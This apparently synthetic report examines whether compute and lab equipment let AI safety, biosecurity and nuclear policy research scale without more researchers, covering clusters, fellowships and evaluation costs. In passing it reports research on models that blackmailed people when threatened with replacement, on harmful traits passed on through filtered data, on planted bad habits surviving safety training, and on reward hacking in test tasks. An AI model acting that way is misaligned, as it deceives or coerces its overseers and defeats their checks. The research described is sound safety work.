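# Compute and laboratory infrastructure as ways to scale research without more researchers

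## Labour, equipment and how much money a field can absorb

A research budget pays for people's time and for the things they work with, such as computers, laboratories, instruments, chemicals and data. The balance varies widely, from philosophy, which needs little beyond salaries and a library, to particle physics, which needs machines shared by thousands of researchers. Funders care about the balance because skilled researchers take years to train, while equipment can be ordered within weeks. If extra equipment lets existing researchers produce more, a field can use new money even when it cannot find new people.

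The question matters in practice for three fields that foundations and governments support to prevent very large harms. AI safety research studies how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. Biosecurity work aims to prevent, detect and contain dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Nuclear policy work aims to lower the risk of nuclear war and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

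This example uses invented figures to compare two one-year grants of $2 million. The salary grant funds eight researchers at $250,000 each, including benefits and overheads. The compute grant funds two researchers at the same rate and spends the other $1.5 million on compute, the rented or owned processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Compute is usually measured in GPU-hours, each being one specialised chip running for an hour. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the compute grant buys 600,000 GPU-hours, or about 68 chips running continuously for a year. A funder that cannot find eight good researchers may still find two. Whether the compute grant does as much good as the salary grant then depends on whether two people can design and interpret enough experiments to make good use of 68 chips.

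### What the work consists of

An empirical AI safety researcher spends most of the day running experiments on AI models. A project might test whether a model with a deliberately planted bad habit keeps it after safety training. The researcher writes code, often with an AI assistant, and fine-tunes a model, which means training it a little further on new examples. They then send the model thousands of queries, grade the responses, often using another model, and spend some hours reading transcripts. If an interesting finding turns out to come from a bug, they start again. Other researchers record a model's internal activity and look for structure in it. All of this requires compute and model access, which ranges from paid queries through a public interface to use of a model's internal weights or unreleased versions. An experiment may need anything from one chip for an afternoon to hundreds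 of chips for weeks.

Biosecurity work is more mixed. Some staff work at the laboratory bench, where they grow pathogens or harmless stand-ins and test vaccines, disinfectants or masks against them. Work on the most dangerous organisms requires a high-containment laboratory (biosafety level 3 or 4), whose staff must complete special training before they may enter. Surveillance teams collect wastewater or swabs, extract the genetic material and search the data for signs of a new outbreak. Many use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can find a pathogen without knowing in advance what to look for. The chemicals for sequencing must be bought again for every sample. Others in the field write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, or plan stockpiles of protective equipment, and a small office planning stockpiles can direct very large purchases.

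Nuclear policy work consists mainly of reading, writing and talking. Analysts at universities and think tanks study arsenals, doctrines and treaties, interview officials and retired officers, publish reports and brief legislators. Some organise unofficial meetings between experts from rival states. A few buy satellite images or computer time for simulations, but most budgets go almost entirely to salaries, with some spent on travel and office rent.

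### Capital, the bar and absorptive capacity

Capital here means whatever a research budget buys other than people's time: equipment, compute, buildings, and materials used up in the work. Economists normally exclude such materials because they do not last, but they count as capital here because a funder can buy more of them without hiring anyone. The capital share is the fraction of a research budget spent on capital, which is zero for the salary grant and 75% for the compute grant. Capital per researcher is yearly spending on capital divided by the number of researchers who use it. For the compute grant, it is $750,000.

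A laboratory building is a large one-off expense that serves many projects, though it then costs money to staff, power and repair. Reagents and rented GPU-hours cost roughly the same again for every experiment, so spending on them rises and falls with the number of experiments. A computing cluster that a grant buys outright is infrastructure, like the building, whereas hours rented on somebody else's cluster are gone when the experiment ends. Yearly comparisons can account for this difference by dividing the price of a lasting purchase by the years it serves. A $30 million laboratory that lasts 20 years then counts as $1.5 million a year, plus its running costs. This annual figure hides the timing of the spending, which matters to a funder with money to place this year, because the field takes the whole $30 million at the start and then nothing like it for two decades.

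A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend in a year before the next dollar does less good than a funder requires to make a grant. That minimum good per dollar is called the funder's bar. Almost any field can spend more than its absorptive capacity, by paying higher salaries for the same work or running experiments that nobody needs. The same field has more absorptive capacity for a funder with a lower bar. A field with an excellent record can still have no capacity left, because capacity depends on how much good the next dollar would do.

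These terms fit together in a short formula:

F = N(w + k) + S

F is the amount of money the field can absorb in a year. N is the number of researchers whose work meets the bar, w is the yearly cost of one of them, and k is the capital each can use before returns fall below the bar. S is spending on purchases that need almost no researchers, such as a stockpile of respirators. This report introduces the formula to compare unlike fields, not to explain how research works.

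Suppose a field has 200 researchers who each cost $200,000 a year and can each use $50,000 of capital (k), and a small office can place another $10 million a year of worthwhile equipment orders (S). The field can then absorb F = 200 × $250,000 + $10 million = $60 million a year, of which $20 million, a third, is capital. If a donor offers another $50 million a year, the field could absorb it by hiring 200 more researchers as good as the present ones, which would double its size. Otherwise, each of the present 200 would have to make good use of $300,000 of capital a year instead of $50,000, or the office would have to find $60 million of worthwhile orders instead of $10 million. A proposal to spend $100 million on compute depends on k, S, or both being large.

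The formula wrongly treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the same assumption in standard economic models of research, which imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The terms also depend on each other. When k is large, the field often needs engineers to keep the machines running, and they count towards N. If several funders compete for the same few people, w rises, which raises F even though the field does no more work.

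### How far equipment can stand in for people

Most of the disagreement about scaling research without hiring is about the size of k. Economists approach it through the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour in producing results. Formally, the elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-minimising organisation raises its ratio of capital to labour when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to capital. Economists call capital and labour complements when the elasticity is below 1, meaning that each depends on the other, and substitutes when it is above 1, meaning that either can largely replace the other.

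The usual formula is the CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, K capital, L labour and σ the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula has no direct value, but it approaches Y = √(KL). Fix labour at 1, so that the same people stay in place, and let capital grow from 1 to 10 and then to 100:

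| Elasticity σ | Output at K = 1 | Output at K = 10 | Output at K = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

The top row has a ceiling of 2 because, at σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½ × 1/K + ½). As K grows, the 1/K term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 1/½, or 2. For example, if a project spends half its time waiting for machines and half on human thought, one after the other, faster machines can eliminate the waiting but not shorten the thinking, so the project finishes at most twice as fast.

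Every elasticity σ below 1 implies a ceiling, which with equal weights is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The ceiling rises steeply as σ nears 1, from about 5 at 0.7 to about 30 at 0.83 and 512 at 0.9. A field with an elasticity of 0.9 has a ceiling in principle but would run out of money long before reaching it.

The example also shows where k comes from. If the funder requires each extra unit of capital to add at least 0.1 to output, capital can grow to about 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and to 25 at σ = 1. At σ = 2 there is no limit, because another unit always adds at least 0.25, so the field could absorb any sum without hiring. The researchers and the funder's bar are the same in each case, so the sevenfold difference in k between the top two rows comes entirely from σ.

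### What is known of the real value for AI research

Most evidence on this elasticity comes from outside research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more hardware. Compute is fixed and labour grows in this case, the reverse of the table, but the same ceilings apply because equal weights make the formula symmetrical. The compute-bottleneck objection it examines rests on an estimate of 0.7 from US manufacturing. Forethought reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which means elasticities of roughly 0.45 to 0.87.

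Forethought doubts that such figures transfer. In factory studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, so applying the results to a tenfold or hundredfold increase means extrapolating far outside the data. Estimates over longer periods are also higher, perhaps because organisations need time to rearrange their work around a new mix of inputs. A safety group that received ten times its usual compute would probably need the same adjustment, wasting much of the compute in the first year and less later. Forethought's own guess for AI research is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It bases this guess on judgement, without measurements, about what a great deal of extra research labour could do.

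In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs will buy more compute per employee as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures the strength of that response. They therefore regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to compute prices, with a separate baseline for each company.

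Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that figure the two are strong substitutes, and a funder could usefully keep buying compute for the same staff almost indefinitely. But as companies build larger models, useful experiments may have to grow too, because a finding on a small model may not hold for a big one. So they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models that its research compute could run. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportion. The advice to a funder therefore depends on whether compute is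 measured by its raw quantity or by the number of large experiments it can run.

Neither estimate is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, the raw-compute estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, though they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. The headcounts include operations and product staff. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumption weakens the frontier-experiments version most, because it makes the number of large experiments a constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so that version's very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is little evidence for it.

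The assumed third may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much, though the two ratios may use different definitions of research compute.

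Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate. Tadepalli uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but this is an assumption taken from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also applies to compute that runs AI systems as researchers, which is slightly different from compute for experiments that researchers design.

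That second use of compute matters to funders because it buys something close to labour. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest. With unlimited compute, output can rise to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the researchers produce alone. At his σ of 0.61, this ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on an assumed σ and unlimited compute. But they show that k can change, because the same researchers can use more compute as models take over more of the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues report survey answers in which technical workers put their own productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, and add that such magnitudes are hard to interpret.

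Spending patterns offer another, narrower clue. Cunningham and colleagues show that if an organisation minimises its costs, the share of its budget spent on an input equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one per cent. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two thirds were all compute, one per cent more compute would bring about 0.67% more research effort. This figure holds only near the present mix of inputs. A funder cannot use it to predict the effect of ten times the compute, because for so large a change the result depends on whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is, for example, 0.5 or 2.

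### Why the figures say little about safety research

In Whitfill and Wu's model, output is the quality of a company's algorithms, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Their data don't show how much machine time a safety researcher needs to test, for example, whether a monitoring method catches a deceptive model. But the gap between their two results suggests asking of each safety project whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a modest compute budget pays for many experiments and researchers' time runs out first. If only experiments on the largest models are informative, each one is expensive, and a group outside the companies may lack the model access to run it at any price.

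The estimates also describe companies that already give their staff far more compute than a typical university group has. At σ = 0.5 in the table, going from 1 to 10 units of capital adds 0.8 to output, and going from 10 to 100 adds less than 0.2. A small group with a handful of chips might be on the steep part of the curve while a company team with the same elasticity is on the flat part. The value of k therefore depends on the elasticity, how much capital the researchers already have and the height of the bar.

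Another assumption is that organisations buy the cheapest mix of people and machines. This is a reasonable simplification for a company with a large budget and access to cloud providers. Grant-funded groups often cannot choose their mix, because one grant covers only salaries and another provides compute credits that cannot be spent on salaries. Their ratio of compute to staff reflects their funders' rules more than the needs of the work, so a regression on it would mostly measure the effect of those rules. The AI estimates do not apply to biosecurity or nuclear policy.

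To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise how much labour and experimental compute their teams get, though they concede this would be expensive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes randomised compute budgets. The cheapest suggestion from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. A funder of safety research could put those questions to the groups it already supports. If a group expects nearly as much extra progress from doubling compute alone as from doubling both, it is short of compute. If it expects almost none from doubling compute alone, another compute grant will sit idle until the group hires someone to use it.

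## Shared GPU clusters and compute credits for AI safety researchers outside the companies

A research group outside the AI companies can get compute by joining a cluster that another organisation runs, by accepting credits (prepaid balances with a cloud or AI company), or by renting chips with grant money. The choice affects how much compute each researcher gets, who pays for idle machines, and whether a group that needs fewer chips can use the money to hire someone.

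### The Center for AI Safety cluster

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, lets researchers use a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips for free. It set up the cluster because useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which are so expensive and awkward to run that many researchers outside industry could not take part. The chips are in Oracle's cloud, in 32 machines of eight chips each, according to the center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* as it stood in December 2025. Because the chips are in the cloud, the cluster is a yearly expense.

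Running 256 chips for all 8,760 hours of a year gives about 2.24 million GPU-hours. Thunder Compute (2026), a cloud company that compares its rivals' prices with its own, listed this type of Oracle machine at $4.00 per chip-hour in November 2026. At that rate the cluster is worth about $9.0 million a year. At the $1.09 an hour that Thunder Compute charges for the same chip, the total would be $2.4 million. The actual cost is probably between these figures, because list prices leave out the discounts that long-term customers usually get, and the lower price doesn't cover the very fast network between the Center's machines, which large jobs need.

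Dividing by the number of users is harder because the published counts differ. The Center for AI Safety's year-end newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024), gives about 350 researchers over the cluster's lifetime. WEKA, which sells storage software to the Center, gives more than 200. The Center's website still listed 100 in September 2025, which may be out of date.

| Assumed users | Chips per user, all year | Yearly value per user at $1.09 an hour | At $4.00 an hour |
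|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | $24,400 | $89,700 |
| 200 | 1.3 | $12,200 | $44,900 |
| 350 | 0.7 | $7,000 | $25,600 |

The figure in the bottom row is too low for any single year, since many of the 350 had presumably finished their projects. But even 2.6 chips per user is far fewer than the 34 per researcher in the invented compute grant.

According to the newsletter, the cluster has also supported 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024. If every chip was busy all that year, each 2024 paper used about 29,000 GPU-hours on average, worth between $32,000 and $117,000 at the two prices. If a paper takes two people six months at $250,000 a year each, their time costs $250,000, and compute would make up between 11% and 32% of the total. This is a rough estimate of the capital share for academic safety research.

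The Center asks users to acknowledge the cluster in print, so the count shows how many papers used it, but it is harder to tell how many needed it. One paper on the Center's list describes how a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made Meta's Llama 2 model almost stop refusing harmful requests, and that team could have paid for the chips itself. Without free compute, other papers might have appeared later or tested smaller models.

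The Center for AI Safety doesn't charge users, so it has to ration its chips by rules. Under its published terms, a lead researcher submits a project for approval and may add up to four collaborators without asking again. Approved projects have no cap on GPU-hours. Access lasts until one of the three reviews held each year, when the Center considers the team's output before renewing. Projects that improve a model's general abilities are out of scope, even if they also make the model safer.

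A scheduling program called SLURM then sets the order in which jobs run. Small jobs, jobs that have waited a long time and jobs from groups that have used little compute recently get priority. A group that asks for more chips than it needs will wait longer for later jobs, so the queue, like a price, gives groups some reason not to ask for too many. Jobs must stop after 48 hours unless staff grant an exception. Without one, a single run on the whole cluster could use at most 12,288 GPU-hours, worth about $49,000 at Oracle's price.

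Demand also peaks before the deadlines of the few conferences where academic AI researchers submit most of their papers. The Center warns that reserving chips in the weeks before those deadlines may be impossible. A cluster large enough to meet peak demand would probably be partly idle for the rest of the year.

The Center for AI Safety has narrowed access to its cluster over time. Its undated form *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* reserves places mainly for professors, citing limited capacity. By September 2025 the Center was taking new outside applications only from holders of AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. In November 2026 its *Work overview* still advertised free access for researchers without mentioning this condition.

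Such restrictions are weak evidence of a compute shortage, because demand for almost any useful resource exceeds supply when it is free. Some applicants the Center turned away would have used the chips for experiments that a funder would not have paid for. The Schmidt condition still has the practical advantage of directing chips to groups with people to use them, since Schmidt grantees have already passed one funder's review and have some money for their own time.

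### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund for outside alignment research in 2025. According to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average grant, about £450,000, would pay for just under four years of one researcher's work, assuming £120,000 a year including overheads.

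The fund can add cloud computing and API credits, which pay for queries to a company's models. It also offers regular advice from the Institute's alignment researchers, so expanding the fund takes more of their time as well as more money. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which sell cloud computing or model queries. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million.

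Making credits an optional extra suits this fund because its projects vary so much. The Institute wants contributions from researchers in learning theory, information theory and cognitive science as well as from people who run experiments on models. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, stress provable guarantees of alignment, and somebody working on a proof may need hardly any compute. Giving all 60 projects the same compute allowance would leave some with credits they could not use.

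A high rejection rate at such a fund could mean that good research is going unfunded, as applicants often conclude, or that good researchers are scarce, as funders may conclude. The Institute's website lists the awards without the number of applications, but that number alone would not show which is true. Suppose that a fund receives 600 applications and makes 60 grants, rejecting 90%. If all 540 rejected proposals fell below the bar, another £27 million would achieve little, but if 150 of them cleared it and the fund ran out of money, the field could absorb another £67 million at the average grant size.

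Reviewers' scores for the proposals just below the cut-off would be better evidence than a count of applications, as would later checks on whether the weakest funded projects did nearly as well as the strongest. A count of applications includes people who sent the same idea to several funders and people who already have jobs in the field. Funding someone who already has a job in the field may move them from one project to another without adding a researcher.

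The government's announcement contains one hint that money limited the number of projects. Ministers linked the new pledges from OpenAI, Microsoft and others to a total of £27 million for some 60 projects. At the average grant size, OpenAI's share pays for about 12 of them. If the assessors approved those projects without lowering their standard, at least a dozen good proposals had been waiting for money. The announcement does not give the order of these decisions, so the inference is shaky.

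The same announcement promised a second round that summer. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was still describing grants of up to £1 million, and in some cases more. By August it had closed applications and said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant schemes. A fund can pause because it lacks money, staff to assess and advise projects, or good proposals, so the closure is weak evidence of how much more the field could absorb. It does create a problem for groups that had planned to hire because they expected a second round.

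### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic pays fellows to do safety research for four months, mentored by its staff. Its job advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 offered $3,850 a week in pay and about $15,000 a month for compute. A later Anthropic page gives the same compute figure. The weekly pay comes to about $16,700 a month, so compute is 47% of the combined total. Over four months, a fellow costs roughly $66,700 in pay and $60,000 in compute. Including benefits, office space and mentors' time would lower the compute share.

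When Anthropic started its fellowship programme, it offered $2,100 a week for six months and a shared budget for compute, human data and other research costs. The budget was about $10,000 per fellow per month, or about $60,000 per fellow in total. Anthropic has since shortened the fellowship and raised weekly pay by 83%, while total research money per fellow has stayed about the same. Anthropic may have found it harder to attract good people than to give them enough compute, although general pay rises in the industry could also explain the change.

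MATS, a nonprofit that trains new AI safety researchers, offers still more compute relative to pay. Its fellows for early 2027 receive $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on compute, two and a half times the stipend, and other fellows can spend up to $8,000. This spending is consistent with MATS's view that reducing AI risk is one of the world's most "talent-constrained" challenges, because if talented people are scarce, it is wasteful to leave one waiting for a machine during a 12-week fellowship.

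The table puts these sums on a yearly basis. The share in the last column covers only pay and compute.

| Arrangement | Compute per researcher, as a yearly rate | Compute share |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster, assuming 200 users | $12,200 to $44,900 | none given, as users' pay comes from elsewhere |
| Anthropic fellow | $180,000 | 47% |
| MATS technical fellow | up to $192,000 | up to 71% |
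| Invented compute grant | $750,000 | 75% |

A fellow with a mentor and a ready-made project can presumably use more compute than a doctoral student who also teaches, so the gap between the first two rows may reflect working conditions as much as budgets.

By late 2026 more than 200 people had been through the Anthropic programme, and over 65% of them had published work from it. The earlier advertisement said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The lower figure could be an early sign of falling returns, with compute per fellow constant and excellent applicants or mentors becoming scarcer. But recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and a University of Chicago listing attributes the 80% to a single early cohort. The programme is also no longer entirely about safety. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, lists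 January 2027 tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems.

### What a small team can do with eight chips

At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, $15,000 a month buys 6,000 GPU-hours, or about eight chips running continuously. That is the equivalent of one of the 32 machines in the Center for AI Safety's cluster. The same money would rent the whole cluster for just under 24 hours.

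Memory limits the size of the model that eight chips can run. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which must be held in memory while it runs. At the usual precision, each parameter takes two bytes, so an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can run a model of about 32 billion parameters with some room to spare. Eight A100s have 640 gigabytes, enough to store at most 320 billion parameters with no space left for the calculations. Researchers can fit larger models by storing the parameters less precisely, but this changes the model slightly, which can matter in an experiment on its internal workings.

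Much safety research fits within these limits. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and paid queries to closed ones. In a project on what they called subliminal learning, fellows gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers with no visible connection to owls. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls as well. Harmful traits passed on in the same way, even after the researchers rigorously filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Experiments like this consist of many short training runs with different traits and filters, and these runs suit a single machine.

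Interpretability researchers, who look for structure inside a model, need access to its parameters. Fellows released tools for building attribution graphs, which trace some of the steps by which a model arrives at a particular output. A researcher can then alter one of those steps inside an open model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Other projects don't need their own chips. Fellows tested whether 16 leading models would misbehave when threatened with replacement, using simulated companies where the models could send emails. Some models resorted to blackmail. Such projects mainly require queries and researchers' time to design scenarios and read transcripts.

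Eight chips are far too few to train a leading model from scratch or to repeat a company's full safety training at the company's scale. Outside researchers also cannot get the parameters of closed models, or early versions of unreleased ones, with money alone. For example, they can check the subliminal learning result on any open model, but on a closed model only if the owner sells fine-tuning.

### Public schemes

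Governments have begun to offer compute to researchers in every field, including AI safety. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers apply for time on government supercomputers or for cloud credits and other services that companies contribute. For safety groups, the scheme works much like the Alignment Project's credits, except that they must compete with climate scientists and biologists and don't get an alignment specialist to advise them.

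The National Deep Inference Fabric, also funded by the National Science Foundation, addresses the memory problem. A team at Northeastern University keeps very large open models loaded on shared chips. Researchers write experiments on their laptops and send them to the service, which runs them and returns the results. An experiment might record or change a model's internal activity at a certain layer. Many people can thus share one copy of a model that none of them could afford to run alone. This does little for researchers who want to train models, since each needs a separate copy.

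### Cluster, credits or cash

A shared cluster costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, while a group that rents by the hour pays only for the hours it uses, but at a higher rate. In December 2025, an hour on an H100, the successor to the A100, cost $2.20 to $3.00 on demand and $1.45 to $2.00 under a longer contract, according to *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a price series from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. At the middle of each range, a contract is cheaper only if the chips are busy more than about two thirds of the time. A cluster with 200 users on different projects might keep its chips that busy, but a four-month fellow who spends weeks reading transcripts probably would not.

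Direct evidence of how fully researchers use their compute is scarce, because programmes tend to publish budgets and numbers of users. The best account is WEKA's *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud*, about the Center for AI Safety's cluster. WEKA reports that chips sat idle during training, waiting for data, because the old storage system was slow at finding millions of small files. It says that use of the storage inside the machines rose from 20% to 100% after the Center switched to its product. This figure measures disk use, not how busy the chips were, and WEKA has an interest in making the old system look bad. The fault it describes is common, though, and can be costly. At Oracle's list price, wasting a tenth of the cluster's time costs about $900,000 a year, more than three engineers would at $250,000 each.

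Engineers are therefore part of the cost of a cluster. The Center has a dedicated team that answers users' questions, keeps popular models ready to use and schedules unusually long jobs. The Kempner Institute (2024), an AI research centre at Harvard, planned its own cluster around research software engineers and other technical staff to support projects that use hundreds of chips at once. Schmidt Sciences has advertised for an adviser to assess the GPU needs of the researchers it funds. A group that receives only credits has to do its own engineering, and a doctoral student might spend a month learning to split a model across several machines instead of doing research.

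Cash is the most flexible of the three, but it does not guarantee compute. SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports the same for every type of chip. Customers who had machines kept them despite higher prices. From October 2025 to April 2026, the middle of the contract price range rose from $1.70 to $2.40 an hour, so a fixed sum bought 29% fewer hours by the end. Credits issued in dollars lose value in the same way and also tie the researcher to one supplier. A group with a place on a cluster that had already signed a long contract would have been less affected by the shortage.

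Credits are often cheap for the company that gives them. If its chips would otherwise sit idle, $100 of credits may cost it only a few dollars in electricity. During a shortage, the credits could displace a paying customer, so donations may be smallest when researchers need them most. A foundation that buys credits at full price doesn't save any money this way, so it might as well give cash.

A group given $180,000 in cash can spend it on chips or on most of a year of an engineer's time. It will choose whichever helps it more, so the funder can learn something about k from the choice. A group given $180,000 in credits will probably run every experiment it can before the balance expires, including some it would never have paid for with cash. High use of credits is therefore poor evidence that a group needs more compute. A decision to spend cash on compute is better evidence, provided that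 the group could find a suitable person to hire.

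## Testing frontier models: the cost of runs and the limits of access

An outside group that tests other organisations' models mostly needs queries rather than its own chips. These tests, called evaluations, cover both what a model can do and how it behaves. A group with money can buy more queries within minutes, but good test tasks, people to check the results, and permission to test a model before its release are much harder to buy.

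### What an outside evaluation costs

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit, tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The procedure starts with tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must make sense to someone new to the project, and a program must be able to score the result. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The usual faults in the tasks were confusing instructions, scoring errors, and loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work (reward hacking).

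METR then pays contractors, skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks so it can express a model's ability in human working time. It averages only the times of those who succeed, so a failed attempt presumably costs money and adds nothing to the timing.

For each new model, staff set up access and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, because a poor one can make a capable model fail. They then run every task in the main suite six times independently, for about 1,000 runs. Staff could choose a different number of runs per task, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives eight as typical. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because machines break and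 tasks need fixing. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that look like reward hacking, and staff flag others by hand. Several reviewers then check the flagged runs and correct the scores.

A hypothetical budget shows how these costs divide. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 tasks, each of which takes a skilled person 16 hours. A researcher paid $250,000 a year spends two weeks writing and testing each task, and three contractors attempt it at $150 an hour. Two researchers spend a week setting up each new model. The model makes six runs per task at $300 a run, and two reviewers each spend two hours per run on 100 of the 300 runs.

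| Step | Cost | How often | Can money expand it without more researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing tasks | $480,000 | Once | Barely: outsiders can draft tasks, but researchers must check them |
| Timing people | $360,000 | Once | Yes, if enough qualified contractors will do it |
| Setting up a model | $10,000 | Every model | No |
| Running the model | $90,000 | Every model | Yes |
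| Reviewing runs | $48,000 | Every model | Partly: models can flag runs, but people decide |

Testing one model costs $988,000, of which compute is 9%. Testing ten costs $2.3 million in total, and the compute share rises to 39%. The capital share therefore depends on how many models an evaluator can test before models become good enough to pass nearly every task. The contractors' time is labour, not capital, although a funder can buy it without adding researchers.

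### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) that cover difficult science questions, competition mathematics and software bugs. They multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which companies charge) that models used in Epoch AI's test runs by the lowest listed price at each date from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how cost changed over time for models with the same score.

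The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on the science questions and about 12 on the mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The estimate for software bugs is similar, but it is based on 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold because a fixed score gets easier to reach while the best score keeps rising. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a 1% better score takes 100 times as much computation, so reaching the new record costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did. Recent models use far more computation per question, partly because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

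If the trends continued for two years, matching the score from a test run that costs $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $400, while running the record-holding model would cost between $90,000 and $3.2 million. The estimates for record-holding models are shaky because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven of them per benchmark. Across all the models in their data, the average cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose, and the software test alone cost thousands of dollars on some models.

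An evaluator checking whether cheap models can now do what a leading model did last year will therefore pay less each year, but one who tests every new leading model needs a growing budget to run the same number of tests. Gundlach and colleagues say that such costs are prohibitive for independent and academic benchmarking and favour private firms with capital. In the formula, k for these evaluations is rising. But each dollar also buys less information, so absorptive capacity rises only if funders still find the results worth the price.

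### What $220,000 bought on the Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test whose cost is nearly all compute. The test consists of 68 unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

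Lean removes most of the labour that METR's procedure needs. Nobody has to read a run to find out whether the proof is correct. Contributors to a Google DeepMind project had already written 50 of the statements in Lean, and an AI system drafted the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), each model gets one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so a full run should cost at most $20,400. Epoch tested five models. Four solved nothing, and the fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, at $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

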